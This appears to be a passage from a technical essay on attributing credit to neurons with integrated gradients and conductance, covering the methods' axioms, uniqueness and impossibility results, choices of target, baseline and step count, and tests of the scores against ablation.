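The failure of sensitivity matters more when choosing neurons to edit. Let x rise from 0 to 1 in a network with h₁ = x, h₂ = x(1 − x) and output G = h₁ − 6h₁h₂. At x = 1, the output is 1 and h₂ is back at 0, so only h₁ differs from its starting value. Yet the conductance of h₁ is ∫₀¹ (1 − 6x(1 − x)) dx = 0, and the conductance of h₂ is ∫₀¹ −6x(1 − 2x) dx = 1. So h₂ gets all the credit, even though silencing it at x = 1 changes nothing and silencing h₁ removes the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues treat sensitivity as a consequence of completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues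 point out that this inference requires a monotone path, on which no variable reverses direction as h₂ does here.

The dummy axiom holds on every path but applies to few neurons. A neuron whose value slot is zero qualifies, but one that makes no difference on a single prompt usually doesn't, because G still depends on it at other activations.

Linearity means that when the target function is the difference between two logits, a neuron's score is its score for the first logit minus its score for the second. Logit scores can't be combined this way to get a neuron's score for a probability, because probabilities are not linear in the logits.

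Implementation invariance is the axiom that changes most when we score neurons instead of inputs. For inputs, it rules out methods such as DeepLIFT, whose scores can depend on how a network computes its output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, call the axiom pointless if the method already takes a function, rather than an algorithm, as its object. But two networks with the same outputs can have different neurons. Suppose a neuron scores 0.4 on the layer path, and we replace it with four copies that each have the same incoming weights and a quarter of its outgoing weights. The network's output is the same for every input, but each copy scores 0.1, so all four now rank below a neuron with a score of 0.2. A neuron's score therefore depends on how the layer is divided into units. The axiom holds only once we fix the layer. If two networks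 have the same activations there and the same G, their layer-path scores agree however G is computed.

### Is integrated gradients the only method that fits?

The 2017 argument that integrated gradients is unique had two steps. The first was that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the actual values, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. Both steps turned out to need extra axioms.

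Sundararajan and colleagues note that an average over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. One such average, the Shapley-Shubik method, switches the variables from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each switch. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and actual values (1, 3). On the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller variable, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives x₂ a score of 0. Under Shapley-Shubik, whichever variable switches second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets an average score of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

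An editor can judge a neuron's score against the planned edit. If x₁ and x₂ are neurons, setting either one to 0 removes the whole output, so a score of 0 for x₂ would be badly misleading. But if the edit only reduces x₂ from 3 to 2, the output stays at 1, and the score of 0 is right.

The first step relied on a theorem about cost sharing that Friedman published in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues objected that the theorem assumes costs never fall as demand grows and shares are never negative. A network's output can fall as a variable moves away from its baseline, so scores must be allowed to be negative. Non-monotone paths then also satisfy the four axioms. For F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and actual values of (1, 0), take the path from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1) and finally to (1, 0). The second leg gives x₁ a score of 1, and the last gives x₂ a score of −1. Any monotone path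 would keep x₂ at 0 and give both variables a score of 0.

An axiom called non-decreasing positivity repairs the theorem. Under this axiom, no variable may get a negative score if the output never falls when any variable moves from its baseline towards its actual value. The only methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and dummy are monotone path methods and averages of them. The proof converts the network's function F into a non-decreasing cost function, so that Friedman's theorem applies. A smooth F has a bounded gradient over the range in question, so adding a steep enough linear function makes the sum non-decreasing. Dummy and completeness determine the linear function's scores, and by linearity, subtracting them leaves the scores of F. The result extends to ReLU networks, provided that the paths don't run along the kinks where F has no gradient.

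The repaired theorem does not cover conductance because a neuron's activation can rise and then fall along the input path. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone paths can be useful, not as a reason to reject conductance.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found the gap in the second step. Symmetry restricts the path only when two variables share both their baseline and their actual value, so the path can bend otherwise. For example, suppose each variable with baseline 0 and positive actual value a follows the curve a·tᵃ as t goes from 0 to 1. Variables with equal values move together, so the rule preserves symmetry. But in the min(x₁, x₂) example, x₁ follows t and x₂ follows 3t³, which is the smaller of the two until t reaches about 0.58. x₁ then scores 0.42 and x₂ scores 0.58, whereas the straight line gives them 1 and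 0. Lerma and Lucas still see no reason to give up the straight line, which is the simplest path that works.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closed this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that scores don't depend on a variable's units. Among monotone path methods, only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. The curve a·tᵃ fails the new axiom because changing a variable's units changes a, and therefore the path's shape. The axiom makes good sense for neurons because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its value slot doesn't change the network's outputs. With a baseline of zero, it doesn't change the neuron's layer-path score either.

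Their other characterizations start from different ideas of fairness:

- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is 0, the scores are in proportion to the variables' values. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.
- Symmetric monotonicity: if one function rises at least as steeply in variable i as another does in variable j, everywhere between the baseline and the actual values, then i gets at least as much credit per unit of change as j. For smooth functions, adding completeness, dummy and linearity leaves only integrated gradients.
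- Credit by exponent: in a product such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of 0, x₁ gets 100/101 of the output and x₂ gets 1/101. Shapley-Shubik gives them half each. This rule extends to other smooth functions through their Taylor approximations.

There are sound uniqueness theorems, but each depends on at least one axiom that a reasonable person could reject. In the last example, setting x₂ to 0 removes the whole output, so someone who plans to do that may find x₂'s score of 1/101 unhelpful. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best attribution method is unlikely.

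The theorems also take the baseline as given. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of 1/2 and 1/2, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives 0 and 1. Both results satisfy the axioms because they measure contributions to different changes in F, each starting from its own baseline.

### Equal scores, different edits

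Even a fair score can be a poor predictor of an edit's effect. In the earlier example F = min(1, h₁ + h₂), with both neurons at 1 and a baseline of zero, each neuron scores 0.5 on the layer path, yet ablating either one alone leaves F unchanged.

Ten neurons can have the same scores even when editing them has very different effects. In each row below, all ten activations are 1 and the output is 1.

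| Output function | Score of each neuron | Output after ablating one | Output after ablating nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h₁ + … + h₁₀)/10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| min(1, h₁ + … + h₁₀) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ × h₂ × … × h₁₀ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A better integration path wouldn't help, because the ten neurons are interchangeable in every row of the table. Symmetry therefore requires their scores to be equal, and completeness requires them to add up to 1. Any method that satisfies both axioms, including Shapley-Shubik, must give each neuron 0.1.

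Completeness constrains the sum of the scores only over the whole layer. A subset's scores add up to the effect of ablating it if the output is a sum of two parts, one that depends only on the chosen neurons and one that depends only on the rest. By linearity, we can score the two parts separately. The chosen neurons score zero on the second part by the dummy axiom, and their scores on the first part add up to the change in that part by completeness. The output in the first row of the table splits this way. In the other two rows the neurons interact, and the sum for a subset can be far above or far below the effect of ablation.

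Individual scores can also be larger than the total. If the output rises by 1 because one neuron adds 10 and another subtracts 9, the first neuron has 1,000% of the total score. So if twenty neurons "account for 80%" of a score, ablating them won't necessarily remove 80% of the effect.

Selecting a set of neurons is a different problem from dividing a total among them. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which scores that satisfy the Shapley axioms are a poor guide to which features to keep. The order of scores within a redundant group may not mean much. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint about input features, that ranking two collinear features (features that rise and fall together) amounts to a coin flip.

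### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) ask whether anyone can reliably infer a model's behaviour from the scores of a complete and linear method. Integrated gradients is one such method, and so is SHAP, a popular method based on the same averaging over orders as Shapley-Shubik.

The theorem treats the use of a score as a hypothesis test. Someone has a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether raising a variable would raise the output, and answers it by looking only at the scores. A person who ignores the scores and says "yes" 70% of the time is right in 70% of the cases where the true answer is yes and in 30% of the cases where it is no, so the two rates add up to 1. In the worst case, no rule for reading the scores does better than this kind of guessing.

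Two output functions can give a neuron the same score but respond differently when its activation is changed. For example, F₁(h) = h and F₂(h) = 3h − 2h² are both 0 at the baseline h = 0 and 1 at the actual activation h = 1, so completeness forces a score of 1 in both cases. But doubling the activation raises F₁ to 2 and lowers F₂ to −2, while halving it lowers F₁ to 0.5 and leaves F₂ at 1. The same problem arises with more neurons if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each neuron. Linearity, dummy and completeness then fix each neuron's score at the total change in its own function, which doesn't determine that function's slope at the actual activation.

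The theorem has two assumptions. First, the question concerns the model's behaviour near the actual values, while at least part of the comparison with the baseline takes place further away. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave differently near the actual values but offset the difference elsewhere, as F₁ and F₂ do. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes "moderately rich" and say that neural networks easily qualify.

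Defenders of integrated gradients reply that the theorem doesn't cover linear models, where a score and the distance from the baseline together give the slope everywhere. They add that it doesn't rule out using a plain gradient, which isn't complete, to correctly predict the effect of a very small change. They also note that the theorem is a worst-case result, so trained networks might behave better than the functions in the proof.

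The evidence on trained networks is mixed. Lundstrom and colleagues zeroed units in ResNet-152, an image classifier, in order of their average conductance. In a convolutional layer, accuracy collapsed quickly when they started with the highest scores, and generally stayed higher than under random pruning when they started with the lowest. In a dense layer near the output, the order made little difference. Bilodeau and colleagues report that their result also applies to neural networks on real data. The two findings are compatible because the pruning experiment tests removal, while the theorem concerns behaviour near the actual values.

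Setting a neuron to 0 moves it to the baseline, so the one-neuron path gives the exact effect of that edit. The theorem is a much bigger problem for edits that double an activation or move a value slot slightly, because the score may not even predict the direction of the effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can do worse than the simple brute-force approach of deciding what to find out and then evaluating the model at the relevant values. For neuron editing, this means making the edit and running the model. That is feasible for a shortlist but not for every combination of neurons, since the feed-forward neurons of BERT-base alone form about 680 million pairs. Scores are still useful for deciding which edits to try first.

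### Scores that jump

A small change in the activations can produce a large change in the scores. For example, suppose G = |h₁ − h₂| and the baseline is zero. When h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1.005, h₂ is larger along the whole path, so h₁ scores −1 and h₂ scores 1.005. When h₂ is 0.995 instead, h₁ is larger, and the scores are 1 and −0.995. Changing h₂ by 0.01 therefore reverses the sign of both scores, even though the output is 0.005 and completeness holds in both cases.

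Lundstrom and colleagues use this function to prove that integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz continuous. A score is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed number K such that moving the variables by a distance d changes the score by at most Kd. Here no K is large enough, because the score of h₁ jumps by 2 however close the two points are.

They also give a guarantee for smooth functions. If the gradient has a Lipschitz constant L, the slope for variable i never exceeds M in size, and the variable stays within a range of length R, then its score has a Lipschitz constant of at most M + RL/2. Networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU can meet these conditions, but L is large where the function bends sharply, which makes the guarantee too weak to help. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that if we replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation and keep sharpening it, the scores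 approach those of the ReLU network, provided that the path doesn't run along a kink. A smooth network's score can therefore come very close to having the same jump.

The score is undefined when the inputs to a max are exactly tied along the whole path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), where the function has no gradient at any point on the path. Lerma and Lucas use the same function to correct the 2017 condition for completeness. Having a gradient almost everywhere in space isn't enough, because the path may run through the points where F has none. They prove completeness for Lipschitz continuous functions that have a gradient at almost every point on the path.

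When x₁ = x₂ along the whole path, a program still returns a number, even though the maximum has no gradient there. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so code that computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives all the credit to x₂. Code that computes it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives all the credit to x₁, so implementation invariance fails.

Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, so near-ties are the greater risk. In the |h₁ − h₂| example, an editor looking for the neuron that raises the output would choose h₂ on one prompt and h₁ on an almost identical one.

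## Choosing the target, the baseline and the number of steps

The uniqueness theorems take the target function, the baseline and an exact integral as given. To compute scores in practice, a researcher has to choose the output to explain, the token positions at which to score the neurons, the baseline activations and the number of gradients to average. A poor choice of any of these still produces plausible-looking scores for every neuron.

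### Which output to explain

The obvious target is the probability p_a of the answer token a. The model computes it with the softmax, which divides the exponential of the answer's logit, z_a, by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Two common alternatives are log p_a and the logit difference z_a − z_b, where z_b is the logit of a competing token b. The logit difference equals log p_a − log p_b because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels.

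Suppose only two tokens are possible, and call the logit difference m. A small rise in m raises log p by 1 − p times as much, and p by p(1 − p) times as much. At p = 0.999, both factors are about 0.001. At a single point, this scaling doesn't affect the ranking, since every neuron's gradient shrinks by the same factor. But integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points, and the target determines how much each point counts.

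For example, let m = 12 min(h₁, ½) + 12 max(h₂ − ½, 0), and let the activations h₁ and h₂ rise together from 0 to 1. h₁ raises m from 0 to 6 in the first half of the path, and h₂ raises it from 6 to 12 in the second half.

| Target | Score of h₁ | Score of h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6 | 6 |
| Log-probability | 0.69 | 0.0025 |
| Probability | 0.4975 | 0.0025 |

With either of the last two targets, h₁ gets more than 99% of the credit, because the softmax is already saturated when h₂ starts to act. Yet silencing either neuron lowers m to 6.

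Log-probability gives more weight than probability to changes between small probabilities. If one neuron raises the answer's probability from 0.000001 to 0.001 and another raises it from 0.001 to 0.5, their log-probability scores are 6.9 and 6.2, but their probability scores are 0.001 and 0.499. An average of probability scores over many prompts therefore depends mostly on the prompts where the answer is in doubt.

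The logit difference avoids saturation in the softmax, but it requires a competing token and ignores all other tokens. An edit can raise z_a − z_b without changing the model's answer if a third token has a higher logit than both. For a behaviour that no single token expresses, such as refusing a request, the target can be the average log-probability of several refusals minus that of several compliant replies. With this target, neurons that make all fluent text more likely score close to 0.

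*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* compares three targets on multiple-choice questions, using the same selection procedure for each. The researchers edited 100 neurons to make the model worse, silencing helpful ones and doubling harmful ones, then measured how much of its original accuracy it lost.

| Target | Llama 2 7B | Baichuan 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
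| Probability of the correct letter | 35.4% | 34.3% | 14.4% |
| The same, minus the average for the wrong letters | 39.7% | 33.4% | 15.2% |
| Softmax over the four letters only | 51.4% | 54.2% | 33.0% |

The softmax over four letters gives no credit to a neuron that raises all four logits equally. It beats the plain probability by a large margin, but not on every task, and the figures behind that margin are each the best of several mixes of helpful and harmful neurons. For example, silencing only helpful neurons in Llama 2 7B lowered accuracy at recognising types of names by 48.9% with the plain probability as the target, but by only 38.9% with the four-letter softmax.

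When an answer has several tokens, the usual target is the sum of their log-probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. This target can rank neurons that help with spelling above neurons that recall the answer. Suppose the answer "France" consists of the tokens "F", "ran" and "ce". A neuron that recalls the country raises the probability of "F" from 0.2 to 0.8 and scores 1.39, while a neuron that helps with spelling raises the probability of "ran" after "F" from 0.1 to 0.9 and scores 2.20. Using only the first token removes the spelling neuron, but "F" could also be the start of "Finland". Multiple-choice letters avoid both problems because each answer is a single token.

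### Which token positions to score

A neuron has a separate activation, and so a separate score, at every token position. In a left-to-right language model, the prediction after "The capital of Ireland is" comes from the last position. A neuron active at "Ireland" can affect that prediction only if a later attention layer carries its effect to the last position. No attention layer follows the final feed-forward layer, so every neuron in that layer scores exactly 0 at "Ireland". Scoring at the subject token therefore favours earlier layers, while scoring at the last token can also find neurons that affect the prediction directly.

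An edit to the weights affects a neuron at every position, so the matching score uses a path that changes the neuron at all positions together. This score is the sum of the neuron's scores at each position along that path. Positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum. If a neuron scores +0.3 at "Ireland" and −0.3 at "is", the total is 0, even though a hook that silences it at only one of these positions could change the answer. Summing absolute values prevents this, but the total no longer satisfies completeness, and it favours neurons that are active throughout long prompts.

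When an answer has several tokens, the model's output at the last prompt token directly predicts only the first one. The output at each answer token predicts the next. Using the summed log-probability as the target but scoring neurons only at the last prompt token will therefore miss most of the neurons that produce the rest of the answer.

### Where the path starts

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the target is close to zero and which carries no signal. An image can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, a tiny, carefully constructed change to a photograph of a microscope can make it score zero for "elephant", but using that image as the baseline could introduce artefacts into the attributions. For text, they suggest all-zero word vectors, since training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

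A baseline without signal doesn't always bring the target to zero. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, gave an all-black image to DETR, an object-detection model, and it still produced object boxes and class scores. Zeroing all the neurons in one feed-forward layer leaves the rest of the residual stream in place, so the answer can keep much of its probability. Integrated gradients scores explain only the difference in the target's value between the two ends of the path, so they are hard to interpret unless the researcher reports that value at both ends.

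For neurons, the main candidates are zero, the average activation over a dataset, and the activation on a contrasting prompt. They lead to quite different rankings, as in this example with the target F = h_A + h_B + h_C:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on this prompt | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average activation | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Activation on the contrasting prompt | 3 | 2 | 0 |
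| Score with a baseline of zero | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Score with the average as baseline | 0 | −1 | 1.8 |
| Score with the contrasting prompt as baseline | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Neuron A is equally active on every prompt, so a search for what is special about this prompt should exclude it. It ranks first with a baseline of zero but scores 0 with the other two baselines. The contrasting prompt should have the same structure as the original, so that every token has a counterpart. For "The capital of Ireland is", the contrasting prompt could be "The capital of France is", with the logit of "Dublin" minus the logit of "Paris" as the target.

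With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients can't be used to find silent neurons to amplify. Neuron B's activation is zero, so the factor h̄ − h′ in the formula is 0, and so is its score. The score would still be 0 if the target were h_A + 100h_B + h_C, where raising neuron B's activation to 1 would add 100 to the output.

An input that equals its baseline also gets a score of 0. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that a black baseline mostly fails to highlight dark objects in images. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, had the same problem in BERT. To measure how much each token contributes to a given token's new vector, they used the given token's old vector as the baseline for every token. This forced the given token's contribution to itself to be 0, so they had to estimate it separately, either from a run with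 a baseline of zero or from the attention weights.

Using another baseline only changes which neurons the method misses. With the average as the baseline, neuron A scores zero because its activation always equals its average. A more direct solution is to start the path at the neuron's actual activation and end it at the value that the edit will set. For neuron B, a path from 0 to 1 gives the full effect of switching it on.

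### What can go wrong along the path

An active neuron can also score 0 even though changing its activation can affect the output. Let F = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3), with both activations at 1 and a baseline of zero. On the layer path, the quantity inside the ReLU rises from −3 to −1, so the ReLU stays off and every gradient is 0. Both neurons therefore score 0, although doubling both activations would raise F from 0 to 1. More steps wouldn't help, because the path never reaches the region where the neurons affect F. A path from (1, 1) to (2, 2) reaches that region and gives each neuron a score of 0.5.

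Normalisation can squeeze nearly all of the change into a tiny part of the path. LayerNorm, which many transformers apply to the residual stream, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the vector x by a positive number α multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by α, so

LayerNorm(αx) = LayerNorm(x) for every α above 0

If the path scales the whole residual stream up from zero, everything after the LayerNorm is the same at α = 0.01 as at α = 1, and the entire change happens at α = 0. In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which turns the jump into a very steep rise. If x has a standard deviation of 1 and ε is 0.00001, the normalised vector at α is about α/√(α² + ε) times its final value, so it reaches 95% of that value by α = 0.01. A sum with 20 steps recovers only about 0.5%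 of the change because its first point is at α = 0.05, while a sum with 1,000 steps recovers 84%.

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that the gradient of LayerNorm times its input tends to 0 as ε does. Integrated gradients with a fixed number of steps adds up such gradients at points away from zero, so its sum also tends to 0. Their tests on a vision transformer fit this. They covered the highest-scoring parts of an image first and measured how quickly the model's accuracy fell, with higher numbers meaning a faster fall. Integrated gradients with 50 steps averaged 36.6 over four datasets, no better than the input times a single gradient (37.0). A random order averaged 26.9.

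Conductance can have this problem when its baseline input is all-zero word vectors and a LayerNorm comes soon after. The layer path is safer because it scales the neurons of one layer while the rest of the residual stream stays fixed, so the vector entering the next LayerNorm changes direction as well as length. The problem occurs there only if that layer's output is much larger than everything else in the stream.

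To fix this, Mehri and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant when computing gradients, along with the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in activation functions such as GELU. Together, these changes raised the result for the input times a single gradient only from 37.0 to 38.1, but they raised the result for another method, which also uses the activations and biases of inner layers, from 48.1 to 62.8. However, the modified gradients are not the real network's, and they leave out any effect that an edit has by changing the quantities held constant.

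Even when the path covers the right region, integrated gradients gives the network's behaviour at the unnatural activations halfway along the layer path as much weight as its behaviour near the actual activations.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) attribute the noise to training, which does nothing to keep the gradients smooth, and to depth, which makes them look more and more like random noise. They tracked a classifier's output on 100 photographs as each went from a black image to the full photograph in 200 steps. The output was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. Gradient spikes in the flat stretches can add to the scores of individual pixels even though the output barely changes there.

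The function F(h) = h + 0.01 sin(200πh) shows how misleading a noisy gradient can be. It never differs from h by more than 0.01, but its gradient swings between −5.3 and 7.3. If h rises from 0 to 1, the true score is 1. A sum with 20 equal steps evaluates the gradient only at its peaks and gives 7.28, whereas a sum with 30 steps gives 1.

### How many steps to take

In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with x rising from 0 to 2, five steps gave 0.8 instead of 1, with the gradient taken at the end of each step. Ten steps also give 0.8, because one point lands on the kink at x = 1, where PyTorch takes the slope as 0. Twenty steps give 0.9 and two hundred give 0.99. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step gives exactly 1 with twenty steps, without any extra gradient evaluations.

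Completeness provides a way to check the sum when the true score is unknown. Add up all the scores, and subtract the actual change in the target:

error = |sum of scores − [F(h̄) − F(h′)]|

Measuring the change takes only two forward passes. In the saturation example, the error is 0.2 with five steps and 0.1 with twenty. The check would also reveal the LayerNorm failure, where almost all of the change is missing, and the sum of 7.28 in the noisy example. A sensible procedure is to double the number of steps until the error is a small fraction of the change and the list of top neurons stops changing.

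A small error doesn't show that the individual scores are right, because mistakes can cancel. If F = f(h₁) − f(h₂) and both activations are 2, the true scores are 1 and −1. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8, and the error is 0. The check also can't detect a poor baseline or a flat path. In the ReLU example above, the scores and the change were all 0, so the error was 0. All paths between the same two points give the same total, so the check can't show which path a program follows, unless that path breaks completeness.

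Cui and Fan want to judge interpretation methods by the error between the scores and the quantity they are supposed to explain, instead of by removing parts of the input. But if only the total counts, a method that assigned the whole change to one arbitrary neuron would score perfectly. Checking the total can find arithmetic errors, but only an ablation can test the ranking.

Every extra step adds forward and backward passes. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* uses 16 steps and five questions per task, each with its options in three different orders, which makes 15 prompts. For the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, the layer path would take 15 × 32 × 16 = 7,680 forward and backward passes, and conductance would take 15 × 16 = 240. Using 256 steps instead of 16 would multiply both totals by 16. The points on a path don't depend on each other, so a program with enough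 memory can save time by processing several at once.

### Newer baselines and paths

With any single baseline, a neuron whose activation equals its baseline value scores 0. One remedy is to use many baselines. Expected Gradients, an older method that Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) review in *FRInGe*, draws baselines from the data and averages the resulting scores. The scores then add up to the target's actual value minus its average value over the baselines. For hidden neurons, the baselines could be the activations from a set of other prompts. A neuron that is silent on the current prompt but active on some of the others would no longer automatically score 0. Averaging need not multiply the computation, because each gradient can use a new random baseline and a new random point on the path.

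The choice of baselines still matters. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* warns that random noise is as foreign to the network as a black image. Martino and Tschiatschek cite particle physics work in which averaging over real background events gave more meaningful scores than a baseline of zero. They also mention weighted integrated gradients, a 2025 method that gives more weight to baselines that suit the input better.

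Martino and Tschiatschek's own method, Fisher-Rao Integrated Gradients, aims to end the path at an image for which the network gives every class the same probability. It first finds the shortest route from the actual prediction to a uniform one in Fisher-Rao geometry, a standard way of measuring distances between probability distributions. It then changes the image step by step so that the network's predictions follow the route, and sums the gradients along the way. The image may not reach a perfectly uniform prediction, so they report how far the scores are from adding up and how far the final prediction is from uniform.

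The method was compared with ten others, including Expected Gradients, on six image classifiers. It had the highest average on five of them in a test of whether the size of the scores matches the rise in the model's confidence as parts of the image are restored. On ResNet-18, for example, it got 0.597, compared with 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients. In tests that depend mainly on the order of the scores, a method that gradually blurs the image did better. Ordinary integrated gradients was more stable under small changes to the image on four of the six classifiers. Much of the gain came from a preference for spatially smooth images, but neurons in a feed-forward layer have no spatial arrangement to smooth.

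Myana and colleagues keep the straight path but change how each step divides the credit. They measure the change in the output over a step, δF, and give variable i the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is its gradient and τ controls how evenly the credit spreads. A large τ gives all variables nearly equal shares, so a sudden spike in one gradient has little effect. On average, this method was about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image as the next-best method. But its lead in tests of whether the highest-scoring pixels matter to the prediction was only 0.44%. Stability alone is easy to get, since giving every pixel the same score would be perfectly stable.

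For neurons, the formula has more serious drawbacks. With τ = 3, which worked across several of their models, two variables with gradients of 2 and 0 get 79% and 21% of the credit, even though the second has no effect. All shares are positive, so within a step a neuron that lowers the output gets credit of the same sign as one that raises it. The shares always add up to 1, so the completeness check passes whatever the number of steps. The formula also has no factor for the distance from the baseline, so a silent neuron can get a high score.

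All the evidence for averaged baselines, Fisher-Rao paths and entropy-regularized weights comes from network inputs. Cui and Fan's revised version of integrated gradients can use features from any layer of an image model. Suzuki and colleagues compared baselines for hidden vectors in BERT, but not for single neurons. They checked whether scores for each layer's attention and feed-forward parts combined into the scores for the whole layer. The baseline for the attention part affected this agreement most, and the one for the feed-forward part had little effect. Such agreement shows that the scores are consistent, but not that they predict the effect of an edit. Of the choices discussed here, only the restricted softmax target has support from experiments that edited hidden neurons.

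### Tests where the correct answer is known

Researchers usually don't know the correct scores for a trained language model, so they rely on labels. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) joined 2,000 pairs of passages, one from a story and one containing the answer to a science question. They measured how much more credit each method gave to the relevant words than to the story. Integrated gradients, with log-probability as the target, got between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, so it gave more credit to the story. However, the labels came from two other language models, and the scale is puzzling because a method without negative scores can't exceed 1 on the measure as defined, yet the paper's own method, which has none, got more than 4.

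Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoided the need for labels by building networks whose workings they knew. They set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern in a molecule, and confirmed that the networks made no mistakes on millions of molecules. A correct method should score every atom in the pattern higher than any atom outside it. Integrated gradients did this on all test molecules for 11 of the 14 patterns. When they changed only the final output formula, to take a maximum over the atoms, integrated gradients succeeded for just one pattern, although the networks still classified every molecule correctly. A maximum passes its gradient to only one copy of the pattern, even if the molecule contains several.

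They also used the weights to trace the remaining errors. In two molecules, a carbon atom outside the pattern scored higher than some atoms in it. Scaling that atom alone from zero to its actual value never changed the prediction. But when all the atoms were scaled together, the network came close to its decision threshold partway through, and there the extra atom briefly raised the output. That atom would have scored 0 on a path that scales one atom at a time.

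Matuszek and colleagues then rebuilt one of the networks with redundant signals between neighbouring atoms. It made the same predictions for real molecules, but integrated gradients now spread the credit over atoms outside the pattern. Because the method depends only on the function a network computes, the two networks must differ at the partly scaled inputs along the path, which don't correspond to real molecules. The researchers caution that they built these networks by hand, so the results can't establish how often trained networks behave this way. They also scored atoms rather than hidden neurons.

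## Checking scores against ablation, and the alternative scores

Someone who plans to edit a network can check a ranking by silencing neurons and seeing whether the high-scoring ones change the output most. Dhamdhere and colleagues ran this test on conductance in 2018. Conductance did better than two of the three scores they compared it with, but worse than the gradient times the activation, which fails when an output levels off.

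### The 2018 tests

In the first test, Dhamdhere and colleagues silenced filters in Inception, an image classifier. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each of 100 images, they silenced the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted label's logit fell. They did the same for the other scores, and ran a similar test with 100 sentences on a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

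| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence (the average gradient alone) | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues think the top result is an artefact of the test. They say that ablating a single filter while everything else stays fixed is "pretty much like computing a discrete gradient", so the test favours a score based on the gradient at the actual activations. In the earlier example, F = h₁h₂, gradient times activation gives each neuron the full effect of ablating it, whereas conductance divides that effect between the two.

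Whether this counts as an artefact depends on the purpose of the score. Single ablations are a poor standard for judging whether a score divides credit fairly. But someone who wants to silence one filter needs a score that predicts the effect of ablating it, and gradient times activation predicted that effect better.

The image test covered only the ten filters that each score ranked highest, so it couldn't show whether a score had ranked an important filter too low.

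A second test silenced several filters together. Silencing the filters with the highest conductance changed the network's prediction with an average of 3.7 filters out of 5,484. Three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Silencing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. Dhamdhere and colleagues give no such count for gradient times activation, so we can't tell which of the two leading scores is better for choosing sets of filters.

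Conductance did win a third comparison, which involved no ablation. The researchers used each score to choose a few filters for a group of five labels, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, accuracy over four groups of labels averaged 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the averages were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%. This test shows that a filter carries information about a label, but not that the network uses that information.

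Shrikumar and colleagues tested larger groups of neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, reset them all to those values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores.

| Score | Average error, first layer | Average error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
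| Gradient times difference from the black image | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
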